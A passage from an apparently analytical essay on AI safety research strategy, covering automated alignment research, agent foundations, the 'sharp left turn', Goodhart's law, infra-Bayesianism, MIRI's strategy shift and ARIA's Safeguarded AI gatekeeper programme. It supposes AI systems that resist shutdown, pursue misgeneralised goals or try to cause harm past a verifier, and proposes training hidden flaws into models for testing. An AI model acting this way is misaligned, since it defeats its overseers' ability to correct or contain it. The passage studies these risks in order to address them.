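Another reply is to keep people in charge of choosing the research questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. Frmsaul thinks that automating the tasks with clear scores would free people to build threat models and interpret surprising results. This approach protects against a bad choice of question better than full automation does, but it brings back the bottleneck in step 2, since research can go no faster than people can decide what to measure.

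Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share blind spots. The practical choice may be between automated research with correlated errors and hurried human research with its own errors. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, whatever safety researchers do, has a much stronger reason to accept automated research than someone who thinks governments could slow its development.

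### Barak's doubts about an AI scientist

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, supports using AI for safety research but doubts that an AI scientist will solve the problem. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) gives two reasons for his doubt.

The first is that there will be no gap between building an expert AI researcher and deploying powerful AI widely. AI systems are good at some things and poor at others, many companies are competing, and industries adopt the technology at different speeds. Barak expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be part of many applications that could do great harm. This is a serious problem for any plan that requires alignment research to finish before deployment begins. It is less serious for a gradual plan, in which each generation only has to make the next one safe enough, though the safety work must still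 come before the systems that need it.

Barak's other reason is that making AI safe will take many layers of defence rather than a single brilliant idea, and some of those layers have to be in place beforehand. Finding software vulnerabilities faster, for example, does little for a company that can't send out updates securely. People can also be slow to act on research findings. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of fingerprinting files, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020. The plan's supporters can answer that thousands of automated researchers could do a great deal of routine work as well as look for brilliant ideas, but this doesn't address how long institutions take to change.

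Barak wants companies always to devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power to safety, rather than using AI for safety first and for everything else later. OpenAI, by contrast, promised in 2023 a share of the computing power it had at the time. If a company's computing power doubled every year, 20% of its original stock would be 2.5% of the total after three years.

### A test without a defined problem

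Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from their agents but told them which failure to fix. To find out how automated researchers handle problems that nobody has defined, an experiment would have to withhold the failure as well. It could work like this:

1. The organisers choose an AI researcher whose training data end before a new generation of models comes out, and cut off its internet access.
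2. They give it the previous generation and a description of how the developer will train the new one. It predicts how the new models will misbehave, writes tests for those failures and proposes changes to the training. A human team does the same with equal time and computing power.
3. The organisers seal both sets of answers while users and independent auditors study the new models for a year.
4. They then count how many of the serious failures each side predicted, and how many of its predictions were false alarms. They also train a copy of the new model with each side's changes, to see whether these reduce the failures that side did not predict.

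Chen and colleagues propose something related to the second step, a model that learns from past generations to forecast rare or new failures in the next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) have already tested research ideas with a cut-off date, giving models the literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on its concrete approaches. However, this method rewards a model for predicting what researchers did, so a valuable idea that they all missed would count as a mistake. Comparing predicted failures with those that occurred would avoid this problem, at least for failures that someone eventually noticed.

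The experiment would be slow, and a single generation might produce only about five serious new failures. If the AI researcher predicted three of them and the human team two, the organisers would learn little about which was better. A faster alternative is for one team to train hidden flaws into many models without telling the researchers what kind to look for. That would provide enough cases to compare them meaningfully, but it would include only flaws that the first team could imagine.

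## Agent foundations and the search for what holds for any capable agent

A team that trains hidden flaws into AI models can only use flaws it has thought of. Agent foundations researchers try to avoid this limit by studying what is true of capable agents in general, however people build them. They hope the results will also apply to systems nobody has designed yet.

Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the main problems. Traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment, could model all of it and never had to think about its own parts. A real agent is part of the world, so its model has to fit inside the world it describes, and its own parts can change or work against each other. The forum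 page *Agent Foundations* lists some of the resulting questions, such as how an agent can reason about a world too large to consider as a whole, or reason well before it has worked out everything its beliefs imply.

Agent foundations research starts from the kind of agent that AI development may eventually produce. Nobody knows which architecture or training method will lead to superintelligence, but different methods may produce similar agents. *Two Graphs for why Agent Foundations is Important (according to me)* describes agency as self-reinforcing, because a good planner will use some of its planning to become a better planner. If systems with very different origins converge in this way, a theory of what they converge to will be useful whichever method people use.

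John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations outside MIRI, has a more cautious version. In *The Plan* (2023), he looks for "robust bottlenecks", meaning subproblems that block many plans. A subproblem that comes up in every approach researchers have thought of is more likely to come up in the ones they haven't. For instance, someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work, but would have needed quick prototypes and ways to see electric fields for almost any of them. This is a sensible way to plan under unawareness, but the known approaches aren't a random sample, since people with similar training tend to think of similar ones.

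Agent foundations is therefore open about how the most capable AI systems will be developed and which technical paradigm they will use. Its closed assumptions are that these systems will be agents with something like goals and a model of the world, and that one body of mathematics will describe them all.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), MIRI's Nate Soares gives the main reason for studying the end point rather than today's systems. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and hunger and sexual desire led them to do that well enough. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have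 sex without reproducing.

Soares imagines a company that trains a system to pursue goals described in English, accept shutdown and answer moral questions well. The training works, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes able to master subjects such as physics and bioengineering. It can still use what it learned about thinking accurately, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

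Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, like arithmetic. He calls this an attractor well. Its one free parameter is the system's goal, and nothing comparable pulls that goal towards what people want. A system that reasons well will also notice that being shut down would interfere with almost any goal. Soares expects capabilities to leap, contrary to Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, but his argument depends mainly on capabilities generalising further than goals do.

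Soares's companion essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, goes through other researchers' proposals in imaginary dialogues that he admits may misrepresent them. He argues that training an AI system to be truthful assumes that truthfulness will survive the sharp left turn. Training a second system to report what the first one knows might fail just when the first invents concepts that the second can't read. In his view, splitting AI into narrow services avoids the problem rather than solving it, and either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain the whole problem. He makes partial exceptions for Wentworth, Garrabrant and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose research he thinks would help if it succeeded.

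In the most useful exchange, a researcher points out to Soares that every training step can teach a system both how to achieve things and what to achieve. With a good enough objective, people could train until the system was capable and aligned. Soares answers that many of the gains will come from outside training, much as most human abilities now come from culture and textbooks rather than genes. So the disagreement is partly about where future capabilities will come from. Training that developers supervise can improve goals and abilities together, but developers have much less influence on a system's goals if its capabilities come from what it works out for itself. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how autonomous the systems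 will be. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

Soares admits that the prediction is hard to test in time, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. Good behaviour from current models doesn't count against it, since the imaginary company also saw good behaviour. He says he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence contradicted his model, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds with no sharp turn. But he doesn't name the thresholds, so it is hard to say whether the progress since 2022 should have changed his mind.

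### Goodhart's law and "True Names"

Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he considers the obvious plan of training an AI system to pursue outcomes that people label as good. People sometimes label bad things as good, and the system may learn a goal that matches the labels only in training. Neither problem is serious until the system optimises hard. Then Goodhart's law applies, meaning that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target. Wentworth retells the story of a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it produced and made tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to total weight, it made heavy lumps.

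Some definitions do hold up under optimization pressure, and Wentworth calls these "True Names". Suppose that engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. Making sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one isn't enough. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is its square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0. The right requirement is zero mutual information, which means that observing the leaked signal doesn't change the probabilities of the internal one, so even a clever eavesdropper can't learn anything from it. In this example, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the internal signal completely.

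Wentworth wants definitions this robust for goals, optimisation, abstraction and other components of agency. Researchers could then inspect a system for unintended goals, or specify what it should pursue without leaving loopholes.

A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that no finite set of measurements can establish that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. Let *U* be what people really want and *P* a proxy that is never more than ε away from it. If *p* is the option with the highest *P* and *u* the option with the highest *U*, then

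U(p) ≥ P(p) − ε ≥ P(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε.

Optimising the proxy therefore gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best possible, however strong the optimiser. The factory's targets failed because they were far from what the planners wanted once the nails became tiny or enormous. The guarantee requires the proxy to stay close everywhere, including in situations nobody has imagined, and showing that it does is most of the difficulty.

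Another commenter noticed a limit that matters more for unawareness. A proof about the radio signal covers every possible way of analysing it, including methods that nobody has invented, but not channels that the engineers don't know about, such as the device's vibrations. Proofs can thus rule out a large class of unknown dangers at once, but only if their assumptions hold. If the device leaks anyway, the engineers at least know that an assumption is false and can look for it.

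Even a perfect definition would not be enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can't robustly give an AI system the goal they intend, however well they specify it, because training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues its training objective. This is Wentworth's problem of learned goals again. It makes tools for inspecting a trained system at least as important as good specifications.

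### Which concepts and which agents

Wentworth himself studies natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would form because of how the world is. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, which describes joint work with David Lorell, uses a box of gas as its main example. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so information about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume then contain all the information that helps predict the gas. This holds even for a superintelligence, unless it knows the starting conditions perfectly. If human values also refer to such concepts, people might find the same concepts inside an AI system and direct it towards them.

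The gas is a favourable case, and a commenter on the update doubts that "love" or "humour" are natural in this way, because they may depend on the architecture of human minds. Others object that such a general theory leaves out details that safety depends on.

The word "agent" causes a similar difficulty. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that a system must act as if it were maximising expected utility if nobody can exploit it through a series of trades. Financial markets cast doubt on the apparent support these theorems give to claims about any capable agent. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth described trying to find the utility function of a financial market. There is no sure way to take money from an ideal market, yet economists have shown that it need not behave like any single agent.

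A two-person committee shows how this can happen. Ann prefers tea, Ben prefers coffee, both like money, and the committee accepts a trade only if neither objects. If they have tea, Ann blocks a swap for coffee. If they have coffee, Ben blocks a swap for tea plus a penny. If the committee had a single utility function, the first refusal would mean that tea is worth at least as much as coffee, and the second that coffee is worth at least as much as tea plus a penny. These can't both be true if a penny is worth anything. But nobody can exploit the committee, because no trade it accepts leaves either member worse off.

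This weakens the closed assumption about the destination. A superintelligence might be more like a market or a large organisation than one person with one goal, and theorems about expected-utility maximisers might not apply to it. Researchers can extend the theory to such systems only after they have thought of them.

### Predicting the result without the moves

A weaker chess player can't predict every move of a much stronger one, because anyone who could would play just as well by making those moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, named this problem Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing characters more intelligent than himself. A beginner can still predict that a grandmaster will win, and this result becomes easier to predict as the stronger player's skill increases, even though the moves become harder to predict.

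In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction between easy and hard predictions. It was fairly easy to predict that people would eventually build something physics allowed, such as a rocket to the Moon, but much harder to predict when. They think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would defeat humanity, but hard to predict how it would do so or when superintelligence will arrive.

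The philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anybody can make such predictions about AI in a way that helps with safety. Calling a system aligned, they argue, means predicting that its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, so alignment presupposes a solution to what they call the prediction problem. They consider the reply that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, the Go program, because it is enough to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. They agree about the moves, but ask how an observer would know the system's goal. They discuss three views of what a goal, or utility function, is:

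- If it summarises what the system tends to do, knowing it already requires predicting the behaviour.
- If the system learned it in training, people need some way to find out what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might turn out to want red floors, and start painting once it had access to paint.
- If engineers wrote it into the system directly, knowing it would solve the problem, but they call this "a technological fantasy" for systems like today's.

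*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter restatement, adds that developers can learn a chess program's goals by running it, but that doing the same with a potentially dangerous AI system isn't safe.

The chess analogy only partly withstands this criticism. It supports the claim that a much more capable system would win a conflict with humanity, but the rules of chess guarantee a conflict, and nothing comparable guarantees one between AI and humanity. To explain why they expect one, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training is very unlikely to produce goals compatible with human survival. Someone who accepts this can predict disaster without knowing the system's goal, but would need to know quite a lot about that goal to predict safety. The easy prediction is therefore a warning that gives little help to anyone trying to build a safe system.

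The claim about goals is also less secure than the claim about chess. A commenter on *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* notes that people often take it on faith that safe systems are a vanishingly small share of possible superintelligences, and that nobody seems to have formalised the claim. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, disputes one of the book's central arguments. If an AI system can be safe without sharing most human values, then more of the possible systems are safe than the book suggests.

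Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and suggest that the prediction problem may have no solution. The first premise of their main argument is that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating. The second is that if a simple procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent system would be safe, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result in advance. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

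They concede that the argument fails for probabilities, since a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it. This is a large concession, because Soares already considers provable guarantees "silly" and would call an AI system safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that, with so much at stake, probabilistic predictions need provable margins of error, and that a good controller must contain a model as complex as the system it controls. The claim about controllers seems too strong, because people predict the results of chess games without modeling the moves. Their demand for reliable margins of error is reasonable, but nobody can meet it yet.

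Their argument leaves agent foundations with the task of connecting how a system works inside with what it will pursue. Wentworth plans to understand an AI system's internal concepts well enough to pick out a good goal among them and write it into the part of the system that searches for plans. That would come close to the engineered goal that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a fantasy.

### Realizability and infra-Bayesianism

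Unawareness is a problem for AI systems as well as for the people planning for them. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. Many results showing that this works well assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is the true description of the world. This assumption usually fails for an agent inside the world, which is much smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it.

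The consequences can be bad even in simple cases. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time and gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, but the coin is fair. After 100 tosses with 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis are (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The agent has followed the rules and is almost certain of something false. A later run of tails could make it just as certain of the 30% hypothesis, which is also false.

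Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, replaces single probability distributions with sets of them. The agent follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest:

best action = argmax over *a* of ( min over *p* in *C* of E_p[U(a)] ).

Here *C* is the set of distributions and E_p[U(a)] is the expected utility of action *a* under distribution *p*. Suppose the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 0.7 in any weather, while going without is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

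| Action | Chance of rain 0.2 | Chance of rain 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go without | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent carries the umbrella. A Bayesian agent that settled on a 25% chance of rain would leave it at home, because 0.75 is more than 0.7.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory covers single decisions. Kosoy wants a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that it never rains on even dates, with nothing specified about odd ones. The corresponding set contains every probability distribution under which even dates are dry, however complicated the weather on odd dates is. An agent that learns this pattern can carry an umbrella only on odd dates and get an average payoff of 0.85, whatever the weather on those dates. An incomplete hypothesis can therefore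 be useful, since the agent never needs a correct model of the odd dates.

However, someone still has to specify the set. If the upper limit were 0.28 instead of 0.6, going without the umbrella would be worth 0.72 in the worst case, so the agent would leave it at home. The value of 0.7 "in any weather" is also an assumption, and a hailstorm that shreds umbrellas would make it false. Adding every imaginable disaster to the set doesn't solve this, because if both actions are worth 0 in the worst case, the rule ranks them equally. Infra-Bayesianism therefore handles Knightian uncertainty well and relaxes realizability, but the agent still needs at least one hypothesis that is true, even if incomplete.

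This work is part of Kosoy's larger learning-theoretic agenda. According to the Shallow Review's *Theory* page, the agenda's goal is a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems, defines what it means for two agents to be aligned, and leads to formal requirements for training.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had changed direction several times before it gave up agent foundations. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they thought greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It focused on agent foundations from 2013. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares said in 2020 had "largely failed".

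In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. This was mainly because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and because it had found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings about extinction than it expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic about how much time was left. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later. It considered even this very unlikely to work, but better than any other plan it knew.

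MIRI had changed its mind about timing, and none of these reasons is an argument that the theory was mistaken. Soares estimated in 2022 that research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would take a century to produce a sufficient understanding of minds at the previous decade's pace. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Agent foundations leaves open how superintelligence will be reached, but it can only help if the theory is ready before superintelligence arrives, so the case for working on it still depends on assumptions about pace.

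One commenter on the announcement thought the estimate of a century was too pessimistic, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches, many with similar assumptions, and conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as when Einstein showed that physicists didn't need the ether they had spent decades looking for. Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge partly supports this objection, since nobody can know how long it will take to find an idea that nobody has had, but it gives no reason to expect the idea within nine years.

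The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. A commenter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop sponsoring research the pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope for this kind. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather see people enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to those smarter humans.

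### Agent foundations after MIRI

Demski has continued to work on what *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* calls the Tiling Agents programme. The programme is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety and, more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. An agent building a more capable successor faces Vingean uncertainty itself. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

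Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why an agent that acts only on proofs has difficulty approving a successor that reasons as it does. The agent would have to prove that whatever its own proof system proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system of the usual kind. The agent can approve successors with weaker proof systems, but then each generation is weaker than the last. Manifund's funding proposal *Understanding Trust* applies the same question to when people can justifiably trust AI systems and whether those systems will interfere with human decisions. *Abram Demski*, a page for the MATS research training programme, gives a reason not to rely on experiments alone: intelligent agents can undo patterns that had seemed robust.

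Others have found new organisations. ALTER (2024) reported that its sister project, ALTER-US, had hired Appel and another researcher to work on the learning-theoretic agenda while MIRI was withdrawing from mathematical work. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Dovetail, a group that does mathematical research on the nature of AI agents.

Wentworth and Lorell spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents, a mathematical account of which information about a system is worth keeping. In a gas, for example, an observer can estimate the total energy from many different small regions, and this redundancy helps identify it as a natural summary. By the end of 2025 they were looking for the next step and still couldn't explain how the laws connecting such summaries arise, or how neural networks represent them. If time is short, they plan to give some of the work to AI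 systems, but they expect to be limited by how well people can tell real progress from research that only looks sound.

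## Safeguarded AI and the need for a model of the world

Research that only looks sound is less of a problem when the result is a formal proof, because a small, simple program can check every step. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, that tries to make use of this.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original design. Since tests can cover only a finite number of cases, Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering an infinite family *I* of starting conditions:

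for every *C* in *I*, P(the AI system causes an unsafe outcome in *C*) ≤ p.

This takes a proof, and a proof about what happens in the world needs a mathematical description of the relevant part of it.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple calls the safeguard a "gatekeeper". It works in four steps:

1. AI systems of roughly human ability help scientists and engineers write a world model, which describes mathematically how the setting behaves. People audit every change to it, much as programmers review code.
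2. The people affected agree on a specification of acceptable outcomes. For example, it might require a chance below 1 in 10,000 that anyone suffers a harm they would have escaped if the AI had done nothing.
3. Other AI systems search for a proof that a particular AI controller meets the specification within the world model.
4. A checker tests the proof, and the controller goes into use only if the proof passes.

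Nobody has to trust the system that found the proof, and the controller can be far more capable than any person. The design therefore makes very open assumptions about the controller's goals and reasoning. Its main closed assumption is that people can write a world model that includes everything important to safety.

ARIA would build a general language for writing models, because Dalrymple didn't want to fix a list of the kinds of things that exist. Experts in different fields could use the language to write their own models and connect them. For example, a model of an epidemic could feed into a model of the power grid, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

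### A tank that must not overflow

One version of the design checks each action just before the AI takes it, and keeps a simple backup controller ready. Suppose an AI system controls the inlet of a water tank 10 metres deep. The world model allows rain to add anything from 0 to 0.2 metres a minute, and assigns no probabilities within that range. The backup can shut the inlet immediately and open a drain, which takes a minute to open and then removes 0.5 metres a minute.

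Before each one-minute action, the checker calculates where the level would end under the heaviest rain in the model, and approves the action only if the result is at or below 9.8 metres. The backup can always recover from there, because the level reaches at most 10 metres while the drain opens, then falls by at least 0.3 metres a minute. With the tank at 9.0 metres, the AI may add 0.5 metres, because the level would end at 9.7 at most. If it tries to add 0.8, the level could reach 10.0, so the checker refuses and the backup takes over. Every approved action leaves the tank in a state the backup can handle, so by induction the tank never overflows, even if the AI is trying to flood the site.

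Now suppose a dam breaks upstream and adds a metre of water in one minute. If the tank was at 9.5 metres, it overflows. There is no mistake in the proof, but the world model didn't include dams. A faulty level sensor could cause the same failure. In general,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the model holds) + P(something happens outside the model).

If the proof limits the risk within the model to 0.01% a year and the chance of an event outside the model is 1% a year, the total risk is at most 1.01% a year. A perfect proof, which reduced the risk within the model to zero, would lower that limit only to 1%. That 1% is as hard to defend as any other probability assigned to an unlisted scenario.

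Engineers can monitor whether the world still matches the model, as Dalrymple proposed. If the inlet is shut and the level rises by 0.3 metres in a minute, the model is wrong and people should step in. This works well when the tank is half full, but at 9.8 metres the tank would overflow just as the alarm went off.

They can also widen the model. If it allows for one surge of up to a metre at any time, the checker has to keep a metre in reserve, and the AI can fill the tank only to 8.6 metres instead of 9.6. That reserve protects against any single surge of that size, whether it comes from a burst water main or a cause nobody has thought of. It doesn't protect against poison in the water, because the model has no variable for poison. And if the model allowed an extra metre every minute, the drain couldn't remove water fast enough and no proof of safety would exist.

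### Can people model the real world well enough?

Dalrymple's programme was one of several similar proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues grouped together in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper defined the approach by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The proposals included work by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and a 2023 paper in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof could control even very advanced AI. They wanted DNA synthesis machines, for instance, to run only with a proof of safety.

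Critics mostly accept the mathematics and doubt the world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares one such proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Other critics point out that makers of self-driving cars would profit enormously from a proof that a car won't crash, yet nobody has one. The sensors are noisy, and the car can't know how many people are nearby or what they will do. Engineers formally verified part of the landing system of NASA's Perseverance rover, but this ruled out errors in the design and proved nothing about the surface of Mars.

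Dalrymple's design includes a partial reply. A world model can leave some behaviour unspecified within limits, as the tank model does with rain, so it doesn't have to predict everything. In the thesis, Dalrymple calls for a mathematical language that handles Knightian uncertainty as well as probability, and cites infra-Bayesianism as one source for it. Dalrymple also wanted to begin with narrow domains that scientists already understand and where small differences in starting conditions don't make outcomes unpredictable. One example is balancing an electricity grid, which is difficult mainly because the grid has so many components.

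This reply works well for the grid but poorly for pathogens, and each side is probably right about its own examples. Starting with narrow domains also limits what the guarantees can do. Most fears about advanced AI concern general-purpose systems that talk to people, write software and do research, and nobody has a model of everything those activities affect. Even some of Dalrymple's suggested domains, such as epidemics, depend heavily on how people react. Leaving behaviour unspecified doesn't help with harms the model can't describe, such as the poison.

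The talk's other main objection is that generally capable AI would outcompete verified tools. Dalrymple had considered this too, and his answer depended on politics.

### A plan that needed time and cooperation

In the programme's most ambitious theory of change, scientists would come to agree that gatekeepers work, and the main AI powers would agree to use frontier AI only behind them. These restricted systems would then help defend humanity against rogue AI. Dalrymple thought this might be possible if it took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones along the way.

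A simple game shows why the players might agree. Winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1, and a catastrophic accident is worth 0. Dalrymple assumes that the chance of an accident is 50% with unrestricted AI and 0.6% with gatekeepers, and that the restrictions last ten years. Each player's expected payoffs are then:

| | Other player uses gatekeepers | Other player doesn't |
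|---|---|---|
| Uses gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Doesn't | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If *x* is the probability that the other player will use gatekeepers, using them is better when

0.66x + 0.08(1 − x) > 0.51x + 0.28(1 − x),

which means that *x* has to be above about 57%. Under these assumptions the players don't need to be altruistic, but they do need a fair amount of confidence in each other.

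### The change of direction

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call of June 2025 describes a secure facility that would contain frontier AI while using it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. ARIA planned to spend £18 million of the budget on the machine-learning part of the work and give all of it to one non-profit organisation. Companies and universities could not host the work directly because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its governance and security standards. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

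By the end of November, ARIA had stopped the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that the evaluation group METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. When he told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

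ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's modelling languages, its proof-checking software and the interfaces people would use to audit the results. Dalrymple hoped AI companies would train their own models on these tools, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

ARIA then changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned round of funding for physical systems and making cybersecurity the main focus. The agency explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper around one company's AI offers much less protection if attackers can get a similar system that has no gatekeeper. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had written about the problem of epistemic access, took over as director.

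In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because frontier AI had advanced at an unexpected pace and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software.

### What the change did not test

Several of the original assumptions had failed or become doubtful, but the one that critics disputed most was not among them.

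| Assumption in the original plan | Position by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pace: a dedicated organisation would have to develop the machine-learning methods | ARIA expected general progress to supply many of them |
| Politics: the main AI powers might agree on gatekeepers in time | ARIA considered this less likely |
| Access: the most dangerous AI might stay out of public hands | ARIA considered this false |
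| World models: people can model a setting well enough for a proof to be worth having | Largely untested |

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before choosing anyone to do it, and the next round of physical applications before anyone could build a full product. So the change of direction is no evidence for or against the critics' view of world models. Faster AI progress even helps with one part of the original plan, because better models find proofs more easily.

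Researchers could test the assumption without waiting for advanced AI. They could write a model of a regional electricity grid using records up to 2020, then count how often the grid later did something the model ruled out. This would give a rough frequency for events outside the model. Researchers would learn little from it about rare disasters, or about what happens when a very capable AI system starts making the decisions.

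A model is easier to write for cybersecurity. In the call for proposals *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), ARIA argues that attacks made only by "sending bits through wires" exploit behaviour that people can, in principle, describe completely. If a program is proven never to depart from its intended behaviour, such an attacker has nothing to exploit. The argument doesn't cover attacks that trick employees or exploit misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave more than half the cost.

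The call also warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit real ones, and that the trusted hardware and software may not behave as assumed. ARIA therefore plans to pay a red team to attack the verified software. In each eight-week cycle, three to six teams spend six weeks building and verifying software, the red team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for choosing a harder target. A successful attack would help show what the models had left out.

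### What the programme has produced

Most of the output so far is theory. ARIA lists 22 theory projects under *Safeguarded AI*, of which 15 are active and 7 are closed. The closed ones include Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety. In April 2026, two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published work on combining Lyapunov functions, which are mathematical certificates that a system settles into a stable state. Results like this matter for large systems such as power grids, because it is easier to prove their safety part by part than all at once.

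Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is closer to the original idea, but ARIA hasn't reported a physical system running with a proved limit on its risk. The cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, although ARIA still promises on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the winners "in the coming months". The programme ends in late 2027.

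### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The best evidence about what AI can now prove comes from outside ARIA. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to be extremely slow; by ARIA's figures, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

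Most of the project's specifications came from fuzz tests that the libraries already had, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. According to OpenNET's report on the project (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

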